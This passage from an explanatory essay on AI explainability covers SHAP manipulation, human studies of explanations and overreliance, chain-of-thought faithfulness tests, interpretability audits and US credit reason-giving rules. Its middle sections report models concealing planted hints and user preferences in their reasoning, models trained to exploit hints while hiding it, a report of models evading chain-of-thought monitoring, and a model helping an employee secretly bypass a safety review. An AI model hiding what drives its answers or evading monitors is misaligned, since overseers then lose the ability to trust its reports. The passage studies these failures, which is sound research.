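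But this test relies on how the model treats altered records, some of which may describe people who do not exist. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP has the same weakness. If two features always have the same value in real records, SHAP still runs the model on invented records where they differ. Whoever controls the model could change its outputs for those records, which would change the SHAP values without changing the decision about any real person. A dishonest company could use this to hide a model's reliance on race. An auditor who suspected this would have to examine the model itself as well as its outputs.

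## Whether explanations improve judgement or only reassure

Even a faithful list is of little use unless it helps its readers. Experiments with human users measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people feel they understand a model, whether they can predict its outputs, and whether they make better decisions with its help. A loan officer might feel sure she understands the lender's model, and correctly predict that it will refuse an applicant, without noticing that the refusal is a mistake.

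### Feeling that one understands

People overrate their understanding even of everyday things. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, then to explain them or apply what they knew. People consistently rated their understanding lower afterwards. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion.

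*Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that people judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately than their knowledge of explanations. One likely cause is that an explanation's completeness is hard to judge. Someone trying to recall a country's capital can tell whether a name has come to mind, but it is harder to know when an explanation of the tides is complete. Another likely cause is that knowing the names of a system's parts feels like knowing how they work together. A list of top features could easily create this feeling, because it names a model's inputs but reveals little about how the model combines them.

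Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people reading SHAP explanations. Participants played private lenders on a lending website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest. Red or blue shading marked the features that raised or lowered the risk, and participants could also enter invented requests to see what the model predicted. In the larger of two studies, 107 people took part online and rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at five points:

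| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After a test of their understanding | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions about what the model would predict. People got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. In the other study, 40 people did the tasks with a moderator present and got 2.85 right on average. They spent longer writing their accounts of the model, and their ratings had already dropped at that stage, from 4.60 to 3.95.

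These people thought they understood the model better than they did, but the explanations may not have caused most of the illusion. The online group rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, and the rating rose by only 0.42 afterwards. Everyone saw the explanations before taking the test, so the results also don't show how much SHAP helped people predict the model's output.

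Technical training does not reliably protect people from trusting explanations too readily. Chromik and colleagues cite research by Kaur and others in which data scientists and engineers took the charts from explanation tools at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model.

### Reasons without content

If explanations mainly reassure people, an empty one might work as well as a real one. The classic experiment on this has nothing to do with computers. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a university. An experimenter asked each of them to let him or her go first, giving no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than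 the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. These are the shares who agreed:

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The first row is weak evidence that any reason will do. The groups were tiny, so 60% is nine people out of 15 and 93% is 14. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) describes two later experiments, with 42 and 96 people, neither of which replicated the result. In another, with 82 people, "because I don't want to wait" worked less well than "because I feel really sick", which suggests that people listen to the reason. Even in the original experiment, the empty reason made no difference when the favour was large.

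*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanations chose it. Four of the ten who saw real explanations, which described how the app calculated its advice and how certain it was, chose the salad. So did four of the ten who saw explanations meant to be empty, such as that the app needed the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". Trust ratings were similar for both kinds of explanation and generally higher than with no explanation.

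With groups this small, a split as uneven as four against none would occur about 9% of the time even if explanations had no effect. Also, one of the empty explanations was that people would get the best result by following the recommendation. That is a poor justification, but it is a claim about the meal, and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

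*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a similar test of explanations written by a language model. The task was to judge the size of a prediction's error. Every version of the task included the features, their SHAP values and some performance figures. One version added the model's explanation of that prediction, and another added its explanation of a different prediction.

Accuracy was 45.0% without a written explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one. These differences could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the right explanation and to 3.90 with the wrong one, but the second increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

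This result fits the suspicion that fluent explanations reassure people without helping them, but it is too imprecise to rule out a benefit. The right explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 1.24, with a plausible range from 0.68 to 2.28. The experiment measured only what prose adds to a SHAP list, not whether the list itself was useful.

### A price model that people could read

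Rudin's alternative to separate explanations is a model that people can read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested such a model in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the predictions. The two models predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the models.

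In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices. For each apartment, those given a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though people would on average have done better by adopting the model's price.

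The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. Everyone could see how many bedrooms and bathrooms the apartment had, but people who could also see the weights corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices one-tenth as high.

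In the third experiment, with 1,000 people, this difference disappeared. Participants had estimated the price of every apartment before learning about the model, which may have made them look more carefully at the apartments themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. Alternatively, people who could predict the model well may have become attached to their own high guesses of what it would predict.

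A fourth experiment, with 800 people, therefore left out the guessing. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less, so attachment to an earlier guess cannot be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and among them, seeing the weights made no significant difference. A designer could therefore prevent the harm from showing the weights by adding a warning, or perhaps by asking people for their own estimate first.

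Readability did help the researchers, who could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and chose the unusual apartments to exploit this. A readable model can evidently help an expert looking for faults, even if it hinders somebody pricing one apartment after another. Rudin's case for readable models relies mostly on the search for faults, but judges and loan officers are often making one routine decision after another.

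### Advice from an AI that is no better than its user

Several earlier studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI would have done better still without the people. Three of their examples are:

| Task | People alone | People with explained advice | AI alone |
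|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Predicting someone's income category | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 74% | 75% |

When an AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will probably improve their results, whether or not they understand it. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. An explanation raises people's accuracy by *g* points when the AI is right and lowers it by *l* points when the AI is wrong. The overall change is

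*ag* − (1 − *a*)*l*

If the AI is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in people's accuracy on the cases it gets right offsets a loss of just over five points on the cases it gets wrong. An explanation could therefore improve average accuracy while making people considerably worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the LSAT, it was a short argument written by a person. People judging reviews could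 earn a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by always copying the AI.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw LIME's highlights for the AI's chosen answer, they were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

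The averages do not show overreliance, the tendency to follow advice even when it is wrong. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Poor explanations were probably not the main cause, because highlights chosen by a person did not significantly improve the results either.

On LSAT questions, 63% of people who saw one type of explanation found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. A company that judged explanations by customer satisfaction would conclude that this type worked.

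### Where explanations have helped

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people usually judge correctly by themselves. Participants learned the right answer after each review, so they may have noticed these obvious mistakes and relied on the AI less.

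How easily people can check an explanation probably matters too. A reader can compare a highlighted sentence with the rest of a short review in a few seconds, but checking an argument about a logic question can take as much work as answering it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance. But Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues warn that a system that explains its own mistakes may mislead people, particularly when they cannot easily judge whether it is right.

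One way to make checking easier is to also show the case against the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues tried this whenever the AI's confidence was low. For example, they highlighted the most negative sentence in a review that the AI had called positive. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the AI helps only if people can work out the right answer themselves.

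Similar past cases may be more useful than a list of features. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments, one using tables of personal data and the other using text, in which Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on people without special expertise. Only the past cases improved overall performance. On the tables, people who saw which features mattered did worse than the control group. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, the control group had no AI advice, so part of the benefit may have come from the advice. But the advice cannot explain why past cases worked better than features, since both groups received it.

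An example lets people use their own knowledge of the subject. A lender can look at two past borrowers and decide whether they resemble the applicant, whereas few people can tell whether −18.75 is the right number for a missed payment. Expertise may matter for the same reason. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier research in which no type of explanation helped people much if they knew little about the subject. It adds that people with little prior knowledge are especially likely to trust incorrect advice that sounds plausible. Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they knew about asthma, and the data scientists who misread their charts may have lacked equivalent knowledge of their data.

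Explanations also seem more useful for finding a fault in a model than for deciding a single case. The students who saw LIME's pictures of wolves and snow were judging whether to trust a classifier, and one clear pattern was enough for that. Someone judging a single beer review needs to know whether the AI is wrong about that review, and a list of the words it relied on often looks much the same whether it is right or wrong.

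### Short tasks and low stakes

Most of these experiments asked people to make many quick decisions that had no effect on anyone else. Participants spent about 17 seconds on each beer review, and the average participant finished the session in 13 minutes and earned $3.35. A doctor has more reason to examine an explanation carefully, though perhaps less time. The copying-machine experiment suggests that people pay more attention to reasons when agreeing would inconvenience them, but its groups were small and other researchers could not replicate the main result.

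In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people judging reviews learned the right answer after each one. A parole officer may wait years to find out whether a prediction was correct, and will never find out what a prisoner who was denied parole would have done if released. Without that feedback, people would have less chance to discover when a model makes mistakes, so overreliance could be worse than in the study.

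Researchers are looking for cheaper ways to run such tests. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* tried AI models in place of human participants. On the text task, the models were so accurate without advice that explanations could do little to improve their accuracy, so they were poor substitutes for people who struggle with the task.

The participants were also nearly always using a model, as a lender would, rather than subject to its decisions. The results therefore count against giving loan officers a short list in the hope that they will catch the model's mistakes, but the studies didn't test the main use Wachter and colleagues had in mind, which was helping the person who had been refused. A direct test would give some refused applicants a counterfactual explanation and others only the decision, then count how many in each group found an error in their file or got a loan the next time they applied.

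## Whether a language model's stated reasons match what it computes

In most of those experiments, a separate procedure or a person produced the explanation, but a language model can write its own. If a bank uses one to screen loan applications and asks why it rejected an applicant, the model might reply that she has missed three payments and owes too much. The reply reads like a loan officer's, but it may be no more accurate than Claude's claim to have added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1.

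People also write lists of principles to guide or describe language models. A developer may publish principles for its model, such as "treat applicants with the same finances alike". Researchers may infer principles from a model's choices, for instance that it prefers longer answers.

A model's stated reasons are an account of how it reached one answer, so they are wrong if it reached the answer some other way. Principles inferred from a model's behaviour describe only a pattern in that behaviour. A developer's principles are rules for how the model should behave, so they do not become false when the model breaks them.

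### Planting a hint

A model's stated reason is hard to check when nobody knows the real one, so researchers introduce a possible cause themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the answer options to favour one of them. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured option but never mentioned the order, and they wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

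Developers have since moved on from those models to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

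Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed this answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. A third put it in a metadata tag, a fourth described it as the answer the automatic grader expected, and a fifth presented it as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth moved it to the top of the options.

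The five written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and did not reliably increase with model size. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time.

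The last figure may be too harsh on the models. They switched answers 186 times when the wrong answer was moved to the top, and some of those switches were probably due to chance. If 186 of the 650 switches attributed to the "earlier answer" hint were also due to chance, the models had no influence to acknowledge in more than a quarter of the 650. They would still have acknowledged the hint in only about half of the rest.

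### What counts as admitting it

These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of language models to judge the unclear cases raised this to 82.6%. With Sonnet as the judge, the figure was 69.7%.

The methods disagreed most about the professor hint, where the one that combined keywords and a panel counted 97.3% of cases as acknowledged and Sonnet counted 53.9%. A model that writes "the professor says C" and then argues for C on other grounds mentions the hint without acknowledging that it relied on it. A keyword search would count that mention, but Sonnet looked for acknowledged reliance, which is what somebody contesting a decision would need to know about.

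DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for acknowledging hints in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests the scores differ because his hints were more explicit, his judge counted more responses as acknowledgements, and the model may have been updated. The higher scores of 2026 are therefore not good evidence that models have become more likely to disclose what influenced their answers.

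The chain of thought is also often not what people read. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it:

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and final answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
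| Neither | 11.8% |

The model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 final answers. These counts come from a word search, which is crude because terms such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for unrelated reasons, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. An applicant who received only the model's final answer would therefore get less information than the chain of thought contains.

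### Influences that arrive quietly

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models with subtler influences than a professor's opinion in the middle of a question. They asked for views on matters such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees and revealed the user's own views, for instance that he was conservative, either in his message or through a tool, such as one that retrieves his emails. Sometimes a summary stated the preference, and sometimes the model had to infer it from the emails.

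The researchers then measured how often the answer took the user's side without any record in the chain of thought of a decision to do so:

unrecorded share = (share of answers that take the user's side) × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half the answers take the user's side and 40% of those have a recorded decision, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) take the user's side without a recorded decision.

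All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when they had to infer it. That gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning never changed the gap by more than 7 points.

Models may sometimes not have mentioned the emails because the emails didn't influence them. Each issue had two sides, so a model that ignored the emails would still sometimes take the user's side by coincidence. If models pay less attention to what tools return than to what users say, the gap would exaggerate how much they conceal. Even so, the problem matters for a bank, because a model that screens applications would probably get most of its information from files and databases.

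### Reasoning that nobody has tampered with

Planted hints are artificial, but similar mismatches occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models give the same answer to opposite questions and justify it differently each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument for each answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

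*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the chains of thought a model produced when it gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. They were 96% as similar to each other as chains of thought that led to the same answer, so the stated reasoning probably didn't determine which answer the model gave. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

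One way to find the real cause of a model's answer is to edit the prompt instead of relying on the model's explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in real conversations, proposes causes and tests each one by changing the prompt and collecting new answers. For example, Gemma-3-27B was given a short program containing a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", and it got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused it.

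An investigation like this costs one or two dollars. The test is the same as rerunning a loan application with one entry changed, and it works whether or not the model's stated reasons are accurate.

Karvonen and colleagues also give a reason not to generalise from planted hints. They cite work by Hase and Potts on training models to explain themselves faithfully, in which one method gained 35 points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary test questions.

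### Why flawed reasoning can still be useful

A developer watching for misbehaviour needs only a warning sign, not a complete account of how a model reached each answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has argued that chains of thought can be informative even when they are unfaithful. Young thinks his results support this, since about 88% of the chains of thought contained words related to the hint.

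The omissions may also occur mostly where they do less harm. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so a monitor checking only for harmful hints would have caught most of them.

Repeated checks also help. If a model's chain of thought reveals a problem 70% of the time, the chance that five chains of thought all omit it is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. This assumes that each omission is independent, but a model that has learned not to mention something may leave it out every time. When Anthropic's researchers trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. At a rate of 2%, all five chains of thought would omit the problem about 90% of the time.

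In September 2026, OpenAI reported that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its monitoring of their chains of thought under adversarial conditions.

A chain of thought that reveals a problem is therefore much stronger evidence than one that reveals nothing. Gema and colleagues found the same weakness when they used two other models as monitors to read the transcripts. The monitors did worse the more often a model followed a preference without recording it.

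### Asking a model or looking inside it

An auditor who doubts a model's stated reasons might prefer to examine its internals. It is difficult to test whether this works better than asking the model, because nobody knows what rule an ordinary model actually uses to decide. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore built models whose decision rule they had chosen.

Each of 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, learned to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled fields, using its own rule with one to four conditions. For example, a model deciding whether to break a safety policy might say yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models also learned to state their true rule, a third learned to state a false rule that used entirely different fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

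An automated auditor then saw ten decisions by a model and had to predict others. In some trials, it also received the model's stated reasons, which the researchers obtained by starting a reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model finish the sentence. In others, it received the output of a tool that examined the model's internals. These are some of the average accuracies:

| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | Models that explain truly | Models with no explanation | Models that explain falsely |
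|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching uses the network's gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to a decision. It did better than asking the models to explain their decisions by 5.6 points when the models gave false explanations and by 3.3 points when they had learned no explanation. When the models gave true explanations, asking did slightly better, though the margins of error (about two points either way) overlap. Most of the other internal tools, including circuit tracing, were no better than having no tool.

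Zhong and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference. Relevance patching's scores depended mainly on whether a field was part of the model's rule. Most other tools' scores depended more on which field it was or what value it had, and hardly at all on whether the decision used it. A tool can correctly detect that a model represents a person's age without showing whether age affects the decision.

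The advantage of looking inside is smaller than the table suggests. The researchers also tried a simple program that had no access to the models' internals and was built on the assumption that the rule was a small decision tree. It predicted the next decision by a vote among all the trees it found that fitted the ten decisions. On the models that gave false explanations, it scored 78.5%, practically the same as relevance patching. Knowing in advance that a model follows a short rule therefore helped about as much as looking inside it, but auditors of real language models don't have that knowledge.

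The task also favoured the tools, because the model was small and the fields were neatly labelled. Even so, every method scored about 57 to 61% on rules with four conditions and no explanation, not far above guessing.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three internal tools on natural behaviour, such as the misread program. They asked another AI model to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. None of the tools made these predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone did. The tools usually detected both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

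### Principles that a developer writes

A written principle explains a model's answer only if the principle influenced it. "The model refused because its rules forbid helping with weapons" could be false even if the rule exists and the model did refuse, because the refusal might come from a habit of avoiding certain words. The habit and the rule would lead to the same response in most conversations, but the habit would also make the model refuse to discuss artillery in a history lesson, which the rule allows.

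If a model receives a principle as an instruction in each conversation, auditors can test the principle's effect by removing it and asking again. Karvonen and colleagues give two examples of what this can reveal. In one, a model invented a file name because its instructions told it to reply with a command and "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. In the other, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the investigation traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

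Both principles influenced the model, but nobody reading them would have predicted these results. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so the cases do not show how common the problem is. A principle that shaped a model during training is harder to test, because removing it would require retraining the model.

Principles can be a much better guide if they are precise. *It's 2025* (Baker, 2025) proposes a method called Narrative Learning, in which written rules are the whole classifier. One language model, the overseer, writes instructions for sorting records into two groups. A second, cheaper model, the underling, applies them to each record. The overseer then receives the underling's accuracy and a few of its correct and incorrect decisions, and rewrites the instructions. The first instruction is "choose randomly", and the process stops after three rounds without improvement.

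Baker disguised the records so that the models could not rely on what they had already learned. Data on *Titanic* passengers, for instance, became data on medical treatment. Translated back into the original terms, one set of rules predicts death for anyone travelling with at least four siblings or spouses, for males aged 3.33 or over who boarded at Southampton, and for women who boarded at Queenstown and paid less than 7.7 for their ticket. It predicts survival for everyone else.

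He reports that the method beat seven other methods on five of six data sets. It was right 78.4% of the time on the *Titanic* data, compared with 76.5% for the best alternative, an explainable boosting machine. On German credit records, it scored 68.1%, slightly below the 69.1% from always predicting the more common outcome. That baseline scored under 50% on the other five data sets, which is odd when there are only two outcomes, so the test records may have been few or unlike the training records. The results suggest that the method is promising, but they don't prove that it is superior.

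Baker values this approach because the customer and the computer get the same text, so the explanation is exactly the model. But the underling, the language model that applies the text, is a black box that can misapply a rule, and one of the models Baker tried could not follow the instructions at all. If the rules are as precise as those for the *Titanic*, turning them into ordinary code would remove the need for the underling and produce the kind of model that Rudin recommends. This isn't possible with a vague rule such as "refuse applicants whose finances look unstable", because the underling has to decide what "unstable" means, and the list doesn't include its reasons for that decision.

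The published scores also come from a vote among three sets of rules, so a customer would have to read all three. Baker used the variety of the rules' vocabulary as a rough guide to their difficulty, but left testing whether people understand the rules for future work.

A chatbot's principles are more like the vague rule than the precise ones. They use words such as "harmful" and "fair", so how they apply depends mostly on how the model interprets those words.

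### Principles inferred from choices

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead starts from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the one they prefer, and looks for a short constitution that would lead a language model to make the same choices.

A language model first proposes principles that might account for the choices. The procedure then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests these on the data and discards the ones that do badly. Formally, it looks for the constitution *c* that maximises

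agreement(original choices, choices a language model makes using *c*), with at most *n* principles in *c*

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match, so random guessing would score about 50%. Like other fidelity scores, it can be high even when the listed criteria aren't the real reasons for the choices. If thorough answers are usually long, the list might include "prefer the longer answer" when people wanted the thorough one.

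The list may also contribute little to a high score. Suppose a language model reconstructs 75% of the choices with a constitution, but 70% without one because it already has similar preferences. The list would then add only 5 points. That gain is a better measure of how much the principles explain than the 75% total.

The constitution describes the preferences of whoever chose between the answers. Developers often train models on such choices, but a model can learn something other than what the people intended. To describe the model, researchers would have to apply the procedure to the model's own choices.

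Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, used short lists of rules to explain models much simpler than language models. They asked 54 people to rank recipes and trained a small neural network on each person's preferences. A program called ILASP then searched for up to five logical rules that reproduced a network's choices between pairs of recipes. In one example, the rules penalise dairy in first courses and stewed dishes, and reward difficulty, meat and vegetables. The rules apply in order of priority, so a lower rule matters only when the ones above it leave a tie.

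The rules agreed with the networks about 70% of the time, considerably better than guessing, since a network could prefer either recipe or be uncertain. The researchers reported results only for the ten people whose networks were most accurate. ILASP's running time generally grew exponentially with the amount of data, so they reduced the ingredients to 12 broad groups to keep it manageable. Open-ended text has no comparable ready-made set of features.

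The 70% is not directly comparable with an agreement score from Inverse Constitutional AI. A logic program applies ILASP's rules the same way every time, so the 70% measures only what the rules capture, whereas an agreement score also depends on the judgement of the language model that reads the list.

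## Trade secrets and the legal duty to give reasons

Most of the checks described so far require running the model, which the people it is used to assess can rarely do. A lender that refuses an applicant gives a list of reasons but keeps the model secret. Laws in the United States and the European Union require the lender to give reasons, but leave it considerable freedom in choosing them and give the applicant few ways to check them.

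### Why owners keep their models secret

Companies usually keep their models secret because of competition. A lender may spend years collecting records and improving a model that a rival could copy in minutes. EU law protects such information as a trade secret if people in the business do not generally know it, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

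Owners also worry about gaming. Anyone who had the word weights from Burrell's spam filter could reword a scam until it got through. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed. If a higher credit score really meant that someone was more likely to repay, people who worked to raise their scores would become better borrowers. That is true of someone who pays off a debt, but not of someone who only asks for a higher credit limit, and a reworded scam is still a scam.

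Privacy can also be a reason to withhold an explanation. A lender that explained a refusal by showing the most similar past borrowers would reveal information about them.

These are good reasons to keep a model secret from rivals, spammers or the general public, but much weaker reasons to keep it secret from a judge or regulator who has a duty of confidentiality.

Some critics suspect a simpler, commercial motive. In *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, Guillaud (2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who argues that nobody will pay for a list of a few conditions they can apply in their heads, whereas a mysterious black box sells. Rudin sees the same incentive.

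The argument applies best to companies that sell scores or software. A bank that builds a model for its own use makes its money from loans, so it could switch to a short list of rules without losing a product. If it still prefers a black box, the reason is more likely to be accuracy, habit or fear that applicants will game the rules. Kayser-Bril thinks legislators could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes, which is close to the stricter of Rudin's two proposals. No law discussed below goes that far; each lets the owner keep the black box but requires an account of it.

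### How an American lender picks its reasons

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules and is administered by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the lender may not say only that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

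CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of these rules, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason.

To find the principal reasons behind a score, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest short become the reasons. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 150 points, and an applicant has 105:

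| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 50 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Debt | 30 | 50 | 20 | 52 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 36 | 16 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 20 | 5 | 40 | 25 |

If the lender gives two reasons and compares the applicant with people who barely passed, it will name her debt and the length of her credit history. If it compares her with all applicants, it will name her payment record and the length of her residence. The two notices share no reasons, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. The CFPB accepts both methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results.

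The comparison with people who just passed is probably more useful to her, for the reason Shanklin and colleagues gave for using a reference applicant close to the threshold. But she still can't learn from it what she would need to change to pass. She is 45 points short, and matching those people on the two factors in her notice would gain her only 35. She would also have to match their payment record, which the notice does not mention.

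Both methods assume that every factor has its own points, as on a scorecard. A model made of hundreds of decision trees has no separate points for debt, so the lender must first calculate points for each factor with a procedure such as Shapley values. When factors interact, that procedure can leave an important one off the list, and the official comments contain no rule for dividing an interaction's effect among the factors.

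The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had not lived at her address long enough. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. She can use such reasons to check the lender's data for errors, but she cannot learn from them what to change or whether the rule makes sense.

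When a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons must come from what the officer actually reviewed. If software and an officer assess an applicant in turn, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if neither decided the outcome alone.

Many lenders also rely on a credit score from another company. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, then requires them to disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of recent enquiries is one of them). These factors explain only the credit score, so the lender must still give its own reasons for the refusal. If it refused an applicant because of overdue debts in her credit report, it must name the overdue debts and cannot merely say that it used a credit report.

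### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

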